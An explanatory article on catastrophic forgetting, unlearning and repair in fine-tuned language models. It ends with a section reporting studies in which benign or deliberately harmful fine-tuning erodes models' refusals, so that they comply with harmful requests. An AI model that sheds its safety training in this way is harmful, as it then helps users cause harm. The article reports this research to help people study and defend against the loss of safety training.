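# Catastrophic forgetting and knowledge consolidation in fine-tuned language models: gradient ascent, preference optimisation and their side effects

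## What fine-tuning changes in a language model

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained language model on a smaller, more specific set of data. Developers use it to give a general model a skill, a manner or a body of knowledge that it lacks, but it often makes the model worse at things it previously did well. When this loss is large, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. Developers sometimes cause a loss deliberately, to stop a model from reproducing private, copyrighted or dangerous material, and this is called unlearning. Both kinds of loss occur because fine-tuning changes numerical parameters that many of the model's abilities share.

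### Predicting the next token

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The model writes by picking one token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. It answers questions the same way. When asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a model that has stored the fact gives a high probability to "Charles" and then to "Darwin". If fine-tuning damages this stored knowledge, those probabilities fall.

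The probabilities depend on the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The network uses its weights and the input text to compute a raw score, called a logit, for each token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of these powers over all tokens. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, give an example with a vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

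Training needs a measure of error, and for language models this is the cross-entropy loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the text goes on with "all", the loss is about 0.8 (in natural logarithms). If it goes on with "that", which the model thought unlikely, the loss is about 2.5. Gradient descent then works out, for each weight *w*, how the loss *L* would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

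*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here η is the step size. Suppose that the four logits were the weights and that the correct word is "all". The derivative for each logit is then the word's probability, minus 1 for the correct word, which gives −0.56, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A step with η = 1 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.64. It also lowers the probability of "the" from 0.33 to 0.20, since the probabilities must still add up to 1.

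In a real network, the logits are computed from the weights, and a single weight contributes to the logits for a vast range of texts. A training step on one sentence therefore also shifts the predictions for other sentences, including some unrelated ones.

### Kinds of fine-tuning

Pretraining, the first stage of training, runs this procedure over enormous collections of text, mostly from the web. In Jurafsky and Martin's account, the next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer trains the model on instructions and good responses that people or another model wrote in advance. SFT keeps the cross-entropy loss of pretraining and changes only the text.

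In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers instead of learning from prepared ones, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score, or reward, may come from a second model trained on human judgements or from a program that checks, for instance, whether a sum is right. Data are on-policy if the model being trained has just produced them and off-policy otherwise, as in ordinary SFT. In work on preferences, according to the RLHF Book's *Definitions*, "on-policy" also covers text that the same model wrote before the current round of training began.

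Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better answer labelled. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the prompt is a request for help embezzling money, the accepted answer is a refusal, and the rejected answer begins with advice on faking expense reports. Developers can use such pairs to train a reward model for RL. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a reward model.

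DPO and many forms of RL rely on a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model made before the training starts. They use it to measure how far the new model has drifted from the original.

Fine-tuning does not have to change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, freezes each chosen weight matrix *W* and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*. Only *B* and *A* change during training. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 trainable numbers, about 0.4 percent of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. According to lecture slides from Princeton NLP, the idea is that the change a task requires lies in a low-dimensional subspace, so a small matrix product can express it. LoRA and its variants are the default for instruction tuning of open models, according to the same slides. Removing the adapter restores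 the original model exactly, but while the adapter is in place the network computes with *W* + *BA*, so its behaviour can change even though *W* is frozen.

### KL divergence and its two directions

The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions *P* and *Q* over the same outcomes,

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) · log [*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)]

where the sum runs over all outcomes *x*. Each term carries the weight *P*(*x*), so the order of the two distributions matters. Take a model that gave two answers, A and B, with probability 0.5 each before fine-tuning, and that now gives A with probability 0.99 and B with 0.01:

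KL(old ‖ new) = 0.5 · log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.61

KL(new ‖ old) = 0.99 · log(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 · log(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.64

As the new probability of B approaches zero, the first quantity grows without limit, while the second never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. The first weights the loss of B by how often the old model produced it, and the second by how often the new model does, which is almost never.

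Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* shows that SFT and RL correspond to opposite directions of KL divergence. The SFT loss equals KL(data ‖ model) plus a constant, so minimising one minimises the other. This forward direction pushes the model to give some probability to everything that occurs in the data.

For RL, Lambert starts from the common objective of maximising the model π's expected reward *r* minus a penalty, β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), for distance from the reference model π_ref. This is equivalent to minimising KL(π ‖ π*), the reverse direction. The target π* is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(*r*/β) and then rescaled to sum to one. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, and A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0, the target probability of A is 0.73 when β = 1 and above 0.9999 when β = 0.1. A weak penalty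 thus lets the reward override the reference model's probabilities almost entirely. The equivalence holds only with the penalty, and Lambert notes that recent recipes for tool-using models, including those of GLM-5 and Kimi K3, omit it.

### Two tasks and one weight

A model with a single weight *w* can show how learning one task can worsen performance on another. Suppose the error on task A is (*w* − 1)² and the error on task B is (*w* + 1)². Training on A has brought *w* to 1, where A's error is 0 and B's is 4. Training then continues on B alone, with a step size of 0.25. The first step moves *w* to 0, where both errors are 1. The second moves it to −0.5, which cuts B's error to 0.25 and raises A's to 2.25. With further training, *w* approaches −1, where B's error is 0 and A's is 4.

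No value of *w* solves both tasks in this case, but forgetting can occur even when a shared solution exists. Suppose a second weight, *v*, affects only task B, whose error becomes (*w* + *v* + 1)², while A's error stays (*w* − 1)². Setting *w* = 1 and *v* = −2 now solves both tasks completely. Gradient descent on B from *w* = 1, *v* = 0 instead reaches *w* = 0, *v* = −1, because the two derivatives are equal and the weights fall together. Task B's error is then zero, but task A's has risen from 0 to 1. B's loss contains no term for A, so nothing in the procedure favours the solution that keeps A's error at zero. Adding A's examples to the training data supplies the missing term.

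### From addition tables to language models

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported catastrophic forgetting in neural networks in 1989. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes their best-known experiment. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one (1 + 1 to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until it answered all of them correctly, then trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two. Within one to five rounds of the new training, its score on the old sums fell from 100 percent to 20. Five rounds later it was 1 percent, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of them right. In 1990, Roger Ratcliff found similar losses in networks of several sizes and types.

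People also forget a first list of word pairs when they learn a second, but they forget it gradually. Researchers already knew that new learning disturbs old learning in networks, but McCloskey and Cohen complained that colleagues had described the disturbance as mild or easy to avoid.

French attributes catastrophic forgetting to the single set of shared weights that also lets a network generalise to inputs it has not seen before. Training on the first task brings the network to one point in the space of possible weights, and training on the second moves it to another, which may be useless for the first. Even a short move can badly damage performance on the first task, because the space contains what French calls "weight cliffs", where a tiny change in the weights has a large effect on what the network does.

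The early work also produced a measure and a remedy that are still in use. Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn what it had apparently lost, and often found that very little retraining was enough. Later studies found deeper losses as well. The remedy was rehearsal, now more often called replay, which mixes some of the old examples in with the new. All the variants that French reviews reduced forgetting. In 1995 Anthony Robins extended the method to cases where the old examples are gone. He fed random inputs to the trained network, recorded its outputs, and used these pairs in place of the lost data. They reduced forgetting, though less than the original examples did.

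In 1993 McRae and Hetherington found that pretraining networks on random samples from a domain with a strong internal structure eliminated catastrophic interference in later learning. French attributes this to new examples from such a domain resembling the old ones and so not conflicting with them. Pretraining a language model also covers much of the structure of language, but it may not give the same protection, because fine-tuning often trains the model to give a different answer to a familiar kind of question. French singles out similar inputs with different outputs as the case most likely to cause catastrophic forgetting.

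Catastrophic forgetting still occurs in large networks. The review *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) counts it among the most striking differences between deep networks and the human brain. When OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022, its researchers added a term for pretraining text to the RL objective because scores on public language benchmarks had dropped. This was in effect replay, and its purpose, as Lambert quotes the researchers, was "to fix the performance regressions".

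### Forgetting, unlearning and consolidation

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of some of a language model's prior capabilities as a side effect of fine-tuning it for a new ability. Prior capabilities are what the model could do before that round of fine-tuning, on tasks outside it. Consolidation tries to prevent this loss by making existing knowledge resistant to later training while the model takes in new knowledge. The term comes from the study of memory. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed in 1995 that the hippocampus learns new experiences quickly and then gradually trains the neocortex on them, so that new learning does not overwrite old. Two ways to consolidate a network are replay and elastic weight consolidation, which makes the weights that matter most for earlier tasks harder to change.

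Unlearning deliberately removes chosen material from a model and aims to preserve everything else. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, distinguish it from model editing, which replaces one stored fact with another specified in advance, whereas unlearning need not replace what it removes.

People want to remove information from models mostly for legal or safety reasons. Models can memorise and repeat personal details such as social security numbers, while the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act give people rights to have their data erased. Models can also reproduce passages from copyrighted books, and several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles. A model with detailed knowledge of biology could also help someone make a biological weapon.

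Formally, unlearning divides a training set *D* into a forget set *D*_F, whose influence must be removed, and a retain set *D*_R, which is everything else. The standard of success is the retrained model, which the same training procedure would have produced from *D*_R alone. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) define the task as fine-tuning the existing model until it behaves like the retrained one.

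Under this standard, a model can retain some information about a subject in the forget set. If a person's biography is in the forget set but newspaper reports in the retain set mention them, the retrained model will still have learned something about them. A model that gives every true statement about them a probability near zero has therefore forgotten too much.

Training is also partly random, for example in the order of the examples, so one procedure can produce many different models from the same data. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, therefore define exact unlearning as requiring the weights after unlearning to have the same distribution as the weights after retraining. Giving the same answers to a finite list of test questions is not enough. Approximate unlearning relaxes the requirement that the distributions match. Xu and colleagues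 also distinguish removal from suppression, in which the model withholds an answer that someone may still be able to recover.

Retraining on *D*_R would meet the exact standard by definition, but it means paying for the original training run again, and erasure requests can keep arriving. Outside auditors usually cannot retrain the model because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, they have no access to the proprietary data. Researchers avoid these problems on a small scale by using invented data. The benchmark TOFU consists of biographies of 200 fictitious authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them, try to remove 1, 5 or 10 percent, and compare the result with a model fine-tuned only on the rest.

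Some requests do not fit the definition because there is no known *D*_F to leave out. A person's records may be easy to list, but a dangerous capability can arise from a great many documents that nobody has identified. Developers then have to assemble a substitute forget set, and Xu and colleagues warn that one chosen for convenience can miss records that contributed to the knowledge.

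## How forgetting is measured, and whether knowledge is lost or merely unused

Researchers usually measure forgetting by giving a model the same test before and after fine-tuning and comparing the average scores. But an average can stay level while many individual answers change. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 8B base model to follow instructions, about 11 percent of its answers on a broad set of multiple-choice questions went from right to wrong, and about 11 percent went from wrong to right. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) measured these changes question by question, because learning one fact does not make up for forgetting another.

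### Counting changed answers

Harmon and colleagues define forgetting as the share of all questions that a model answers correctly before training and wrongly afterwards. Backward transfer is the share that changes from wrong to correct. The change in the average score equals backward transfer minus forgetting, so a fall from 80 to 70 percent could mean 10 percent forgetting and no backward transfer, or 25 percent forgetting and 15 percent backward transfer.

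On multiple-choice tests, some answers change through luck alone. If a model guesses at random on yes-or-no questions both before and after training, it will be right and then wrong on a quarter of them. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks at random among the *k* options. If its accuracy is *a*, wrong guesses make up 1 − *a* of the questions. For every *k* − 1 wrong guesses there is on average one lucky one, so the model got (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1) of the questions right by luck. The forgetting to expect from chance is this share before training, multiplied by the share of wrong answers after it:

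*F*(chance) = (1 − *a*(before)) / (*k* − 1) · (1 − *a*(after))

If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80 to 70 percent and no answer goes from wrong to right, raw forgetting is 10 percent. Chance accounts for (0.2/3) × 0.3, or 2 percent, which leaves 8 percent. The paper gives about 6 percent for this example, but that does not follow from its formula. The same 2 percent is also subtracted from backward transfer.

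The assumption about guessing also limits how much a model can forget. Under it, a model that scores 80 percent on four-option questions knew 73.3 percent of the answers and guessed another 6.7 percent correctly, so it can forget at most 73.3 percent.

The correction is only approximate. It assumes that questions the model guessed on before training are no more likely than others to be wrong afterwards, but a model that did not know an answer before training often still does not know it. Suppose the model in the example learned nothing new, and so guesses both times on the 26.7 percent of questions it never knew. Chance alone then turns 26.7 × ¾ × ¼ = 5 percent of all answers from wrong to right. The formula subtracts only 2 percent, leaving 3 percent of backward transfer even though the model learned nothing. Corrected figures of two or three percent may therefore be mostly due to chance.

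### Forgetting in released models

Harmon and colleagues applied this measure to almost 30 combinations of model and training, comparing each trained model with the version it started from. The questions came from 12 public benchmarks covering nearly 100 subject areas. The models reasoned step by step before choosing an option, and prompts for base models generally included a few worked examples so that the models would follow the answer format.

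The table gives the share of all answers that changed, after the correction for guessing. Reasoning training uses SFT or RL to teach a model to write out its reasoning before it answers.

| Training | Models | Right to wrong (%) | Wrong to right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B to 32B | 6.4–8.0 | 4.2–6.2 |
| Further pretraining on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
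| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5, 3B to 32B | 6.7–8.5 | 8.2–11.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Instruction tuning of code models | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B to 32B | 8.4–13.0 | 7.4–9.3 |
| Reasoning training of base models | QwQ and three DeepSeek-R1 distillations | 5.4–9.3 | 10.0–15.4 |
| Reasoning training of a mathematics model | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct 7B | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| Reasoning training on little data | s1.1 and LIMO, 7B to 32B | 2.6–7.7 | 5.8–9.1 |
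| Reasoning training on much mixed data | three OpenThinker models | 2.9–12.6 | 5.3–9.7 |
| Reasoning training on much data from one field | Nemotron (code), OpenMath2 (mathematics) | 14.9–28.8 | 4.2–6.7 |

After instruction tuning and most reasoning training, models gained about as many correct answers as they lost, or more. The largest losses followed training on a single field. OpenMath2 lost 28.8 percent of all answers, although its starting model got only 54.5 percent right. INTELLECT-2, which was trained with RL, lost 1.3 percent and gained 1.4 percent. Harmon and colleagues suspect that this training barely changed the model, so its figures suggest how many answers change even when a model learns and forgets little.

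Larger models tended to forget less. After instruction tuning, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder lost 13.0 percent of its answers and the 32-billion-parameter version lost 8.4 percent. The trend is weaker for further pretraining on code, where the 14-billion-parameter model forgot the most.

The losses and gains were also concentrated in different subjects. Gains were largest in mathematics, where instruction tuning turned 16 to 19 percent of the Qwen2.5 models' answers from wrong to right and 4 to 8 percent from right to wrong. The Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning gained 35 percent and lost 3 percent. Losses were largest on questions that Harmon and colleagues group under "culture". With instruction tuning, the Qwen2.5 models lost 12 to 17 percent of these answers and Llama lost 25 percent.

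The large losses in the "culture" and "knowledge" groups don't show that fine-tuning erodes cultural or factual knowledge in general. "Culture" consists of only two tests, one on sports and one on film recommendations, and "knowledge" includes tests of counting objects and story comprehension alongside general facts. Liberal arts, which covers 19 subjects from world religions to microeconomics, lost only 5 to 9 percent during instruction tuning of the Qwen2.5 models.

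Tests with right and wrong answers also miss other changes. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) tested models of up to 80 billion parameters and found that forgetting extended beyond stored facts. Training also markedly changed the models' robustness and default behaviour.

### Heavier forgetting in earlier experiments

Earlier experiments had found much larger losses. In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on five tasks, one after another: simplifying text, responding to emotional stories, writing questions, explaining why two sentences are unrelated, and writing headlines under constraints such as including a given word. They then tested abilities that none of these tasks had trained.

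One test was MMLU, a set of four-option questions on academic and professional subjects. LLaMA-7B's score fell from 37.3 percent to 24.1, slightly below the 25 percent that random guessing would give. BLOOMZ-7.1B fell from 33.1 to 25.6. On reading comprehension, BLOOMZ-7.1B fell from 48.8 to 33.1.

Luo and colleagues measured forgetting by the drop in score, as a fraction of the original, averaged over the five stages of training. By this measure, BLOOMZ lost 9.5 percent of its MMLU performance at 1.1 billion parameters and 18.4 percent at 7.1 billion. They concluded that forgetting worsened with size in this range, but both models finished near the level of guessing, at 23.8 and 25.6 percent. Under Harmon and colleagues' assumption about guessing, the smaller model could originally answer about 3 percent of the questions without guessing, and the larger one about 11 percent. The larger model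 lost more because it started further above the level of guessing, as Luo and colleagues also suggest.

Differences in training probably explain the gap between these results and those for released models. Luo and colleagues trained on one narrow task at a time, while developers of general-purpose models mix many kinds of data and can discard a version that has become worse. Variety also helped in the 2023 experiments. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B that had already learned to follow 52,000 varied instructions, fell only from 39.3 to 29.9 percent on MMLU. When the researchers mixed 10,000 general instructions into LLaMA's training, its score on the humanities questions fell from 34.7 to 30 percent, compared with a fall to 26.8 percent without them.

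### Knowledge that a model has but does not use

Knowledge is lost if the weights no longer contain the information needed to produce it, and unused if they still do but the model does not express it in response to an ordinary prompt. Either can lower a score. Harmon and colleagues note that their measure may count knowledge as forgotten when it has only become harder to elicit, and that backward transfer may likewise reflect better use of old knowledge. Developers who try to remove knowledge on purpose must similarly distinguish removal from suppression.

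In their own tests, forgetting appeared to be large when they gave the Qwen2.5-Coder models the prompts meant for instruction-tuned models. A coder model might answer a question about a US president and then carry on writing code, and the program that marked the responses could not reliably find the answer. When the prompt included a few worked examples, much of the apparent forgetting disappeared. Some of the heavy losses in the table may have a similar cause, since the Nemotron models often placed their answers inside Python code and Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct sometimes produced random text in several languages.

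A small, consistent drop in scores can also reflect a change in how a model writes. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes models trained to reason in Greek. All 12 fine-tuned models showed a commonsense deficit of 3 percentage points. After further checks, the paper attributes this deficit, which had looked like ordinary catastrophic forgetting, to how the models expressed the ability in long answers. Models trained in two phases also left out the requested answer line in 33 to 40 percent of cases, compared with 12 percent after single-phase training. Most such losses appear in generated answers. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), for example, fine-tuning cut accuracy on open trivia questions from 65 to 44 percent while multiple-choice scores held steady.

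### Inferring the wrong task

Suhas Kotha, Jacob Mitchell Springer and Aditi Raghunathan offered a more general explanation in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024). A prompt rarely specifies exactly what kind of text should follow, so a language model in effect infers a task from it and carries out that task. Fine-tuning can bias this inference towards the tasks in the new data while leaving the skills for other tasks intact.

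A simplified version of the idea treats the probability of an answer as a sum over possible tasks:

*P*(answer | prompt) = Σ *P*(task | prompt) · *P*(answer | prompt, task)

A prompt might list English words with their French translations and end with an untranslated word. The model could continue the list or comment on it. Suppose it gives the correct translation with probability 0.9 if it continues the list, and never if it comments. If it continues the list with probability 0.8, it translates the word correctly 72 percent of the time. If fine-tuning on conversations lowers the 0.8 to 0.1, the success rate falls to 9 percent, even though the model translates as accurately as before when it continues the list.

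Kotha and colleagues tested the explanation by rewriting prompts so that they looked less like the fine-tuning data but needed the same skill. Because most fine-tuning data are in English, they translated prompts into other languages. This restored some of the ability to learn from examples in the prompt, which instruction tuning had appeared to remove. Such recovery is strong evidence that a skill was unused rather than lost, since a new prompt changes no weights. If no prompt works, the skill may still be there, because the researchers may not have found the right prompt.

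Other researchers have looked for the inferred task inside the network. *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) gives the model prompts that demonstrate a task and records the average output of each attention head, a component that passes information between positions in the text. It then inserts one head's average at a time while the model reads a corrupted prompt, and measures how much this helps the model give the right answer. Adding up the averages from the most influential heads gives a "function vector", a compact representation of the task. Comparing these vectors before and after fine-tuning can show whether the model's representation of an old task has changed.

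### Spurious forgetting

Zheng, Cai and colleagues ran a controlled test of whether facts survive a collapse in performance in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025). They invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They trained a new model on statements about 100,000 of these people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it to answer questions about 20,000 people who were new to it. Within the first 150 steps of this stage, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent.

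To test whether the model still held the facts, the researchers took copies of it at many points in training. They trained each copy for one pass on questions about half of the original people, then tested it on the other half. This extra training could teach the model again how to answer, but not the answers being tested, because one invented person's birthday can't be inferred from another's. A model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100 percent, and those from the end of training scored 96 percent. Without the extra training, the final model scored only about 20 percent.

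This test is stricter than measuring how quickly a network relearns, as Hetherington and Seidenberg did with much smaller networks. Relearning involves training the network on the items it seems to have forgotten, so part of the improvement may be new learning.

Zheng and colleagues call this kind of failure spurious forgetting. They explain task performance as a combination of underlying knowledge and task alignment, which is the model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular task. A model needs both to answer. Their analysis of the weights suggests that the first 150 steps largely reversed the changes that had taught the model to answer questions about the original people. Later steps changed the weights in nearly perpendicular directions, especially in the layers closest to the input.

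If those layers are responsible, protecting them should help. The researchers froze the lower layers during the last stage and stopped training once the model had learned the new people. Final accuracy on the original people was 44 percent instead of 11. This only partly supports their account, because 44 percent is still far below the 96 percent recovered with the reminder.

Their evidence from ordinary language models is more suggestive than conclusive. Ten training examples that presented LLaMA-2-7B-Chat as an absolutely obedient assistant cut its score on a safety test from 100 percent to 0. Training on refusals to ten harmful requests brought the score back to about 99. But refusing is a fairly simple behaviour, and ten examples might teach it to a model that had never learned it. In another experiment, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct learned the eight tasks of TRACE, a benchmark for sequential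 training. Its accuracy on an earlier task sometimes fell to zero and then rose again while the model was learning a later one.

### How long unused knowledge lasts

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes the same kind of rebound under controlled conditions, again with invented biographies. The model knew two groups of facts, A and B, and then learned new facts that overlapped only with B. Its performance on B stayed mostly intact, but its performance on A collapsed. Performance on A then recovered even though the model was not trained on A again, so the recovered facts must have survived the collapse. With more training, performance on A declined again, this time with lasting loss.

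The proposed explanation is that fine-tuning shifts old memories in two ways. A training step can move them all together, in which case one later shift in the opposite direction can restore them all. Training also makes changes specific to each fact, which slowly build up and move the memories apart until no single adjustment can restore them all. Changing only the fine-tuning data switched the model from catastrophic to spurious forgetting.

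*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar sequence in models trained on an artificial grammar. The researchers deleted some of the grammar's rules and fine-tuned the models on text generated from the rest. The models soon stopped behaving as if the deleted rules existed, but their internal representations deteriorated only after much longer fine-tuning. Whether forgotten knowledge is recoverable may thus depend on how long fine-tuning lasted, which would explain why some experiments find it almost intact and others do not.

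*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) examines 327 wrong answers from a model trained on twenty facts, one after another. The answers concerned facts the model could no longer recall, and 225 of them (69 percent) contained material from a fact it had learned later. This points to confusion between facts more than to a general loss of the ability to answer questions. It does not show that the original facts survived, since a model might also produce a newer fact if the older one were gone.

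### Repairing a model after fine-tuning

Two repair methods from 2026 have been quite successful at restoring abilities without repeating the fine-tuning. Whether their success shows that the old knowledge was still in the model depends on what the repair itself adds.

In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct separately on each of seven tasks, then tested the 14 resulting models on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 55 rose by at least 3 percentage points, 41 changed by less than 3, and 30 fell by at least 3. Still, 13 of the 14 models had at least one fall of that size. The largest was in Qwen's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which fell from 93.0 percent to 1.1 percent after the model was fine-tuned on medical questions.

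Abro and Tahir's repair subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, then uses singular value decomposition to split the difference for each weight matrix into simple patterns of varying strength. They assume that the strong patterns carry the new task and that the weak ones are mostly noise from training. For a square matrix, their method deletes every pattern weaker than about 2.9 times the median strength. It adds the remaining patterns back to the original weights.

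On average, the repair reversed 81 percent of the damage and preserved 73 percent of the unplanned improvements on other benchmarks. The models also kept 97 percent of their performance on the tasks they had been fine-tuned for. On GSM8K, the repair reversed 88 percent of the loss.

These results show that developers can undo much of the damage while keeping what the model gained. They do not show that the fine-tuned model still had the lost abilities, because the repair needs the original weights, which had them. Deleting the entire difference between the old and new weights would restore every old ability because it would restore the old model. Even a plain average of the two sets of weights reversed 76 percent of the damage, although it preserved fewer of the improvements.

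*HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the fine-tuned model's weights unchanged and attaches a small second network to the model. This network reads the model's internal activity and corrects it just before the model chooses its next token. A gate reduces the correction when the prompt concerns the task the model was fine-tuned for. A third network, trained on examples of successful repairs, generates the small network for each newly fine-tuned model, so repairing a new model requires no further training.

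The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B models fine-tuned with LoRA. In their main comparison, the repaired models reached 93.4 percent of the original models' average score on 15 general benchmarks and kept 99.5 percent of their specialised performance. Qwen's average general score was 63.3 before fine-tuning, 54.0 after it and 61.2 after the repair.

Some of this improvement must be new learning. The repair networks learn from general questions with their correct answers, and some repaired models did better than the original. For example, after fine-tuning on DROP, a reading test that requires some arithmetic, the repaired Qwen model averaged 66.7, compared with 63.3 for the original. Because LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, removing the adapter would have restored every old ability anyway. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the same abilities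 would be recoverable after fine-tuning that overwrites those weights.

The repair was also uneven. When Qwen was fine-tuned to classify requests to a voice assistant, its score on MBPP, a programming test, fell from 63.8 to 0, and the repair raised it only to 23.2. This doesn't prove that the rest of the ability was lost, because the repair method may have been too weak to recover it. For example, the same fine-tuning cut the score on a mathematics test from 39.3 to 0. An older method, which prunes the changes to the weights, left it at 0, but Tang and colleagues' method raised it to 35.8. There would be better evidence of loss if a fine-tuned model relearned old facts no faster than a model that never knew them.

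## How fine-tuning weakens refusals and other safety training

After pretraining, chat models learn to decline harmful requests, mainly through SFT and preference training. Later fine-tuning can weaken this behaviour, as it can other abilities, even when the new data contain nothing harmful. A developer who tests the model only on the new task will not see the loss.

### Harmless data, harmful answers

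In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on datasets that well-meaning users might choose. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains instructions about images. Before and after one pass through each dataset, the researchers gave the models 330 harmful requests covering 11 uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the table shows the share that scored 5.

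| Model | New data | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0 | 18.8 |

Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage, but more passes through the data did not always increase it. The models were most likely to comply with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. Deliberately harmful data removed refusals far more thoroughly, and a very small amount was enough.

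Qi and colleagues suggested two reasons why fine-tuning weakens safety training, but didn't test them. The model may forget its safety training, or training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to be harmless. Instruction data could well create such a conflict, since nearly every example shows the model doing what the user asked.

### Newer models and a dispute over measurement

Newer models also lose refusals, though this depends on the kind of fine-tuning data. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues produced 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

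Fine-tuning with LoRA on 1,600 Alpaca examples had this effect in all 21 runs on seven of the models. Dolly had the same effect in 18 of 21 runs, and a set of programming instructions did in 15. Mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact, except in OLMo-2-13B, where mathematics training raised compliance by 23 to 35 points. Changing only the random seed shifted results by up to 26 points, so a single run is weak evidence about a dataset.

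Training all the weights can do much more damage. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 6.2 to 75.4 percent in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 7.3 to 63.6 percent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Llama's MMLU score also fell from 68.6 to 55.0, so the training had also damaged other abilities.

Earlier researchers had blamed the loss of safety training on a few outlying examples whose gradients conflict with it. Guo and colleagues therefore trained Llama models on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least by one measure. The models still gave harmful answers 53 to 55 percent of the time, compared with 63 to 83 percent after training on random examples, which suggests that outliers make the loss worse but aren't necessary for it.

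Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, question how general the damage is. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models with LoRA for five passes through each of five datasets. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes, then less common. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they began.

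One study found faults in how safety is measured after fine-tuning. After training on multiple-choice science questions, models answered safety questions with single letters, and the program that judged the answers marked many of these as unsafe. Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics scored as safer than the original model on one safety benchmark and less safe on another.

Judging errors are unlikely to explain Cao and colleagues' results, because they labelled incoherent text separately and their two judges agreed on whether the model had complied in 98.7 percent of the LoRA answers. But they stopped training after 1,600 examples, so refusals might have recovered with longer training. Refusals did not recover in Guo and colleagues' experiments, where Llama still gave harmful answers 71.2 percent of the time after five passes through 5,000 Alpaca examples.

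### Recognising harm without refusing

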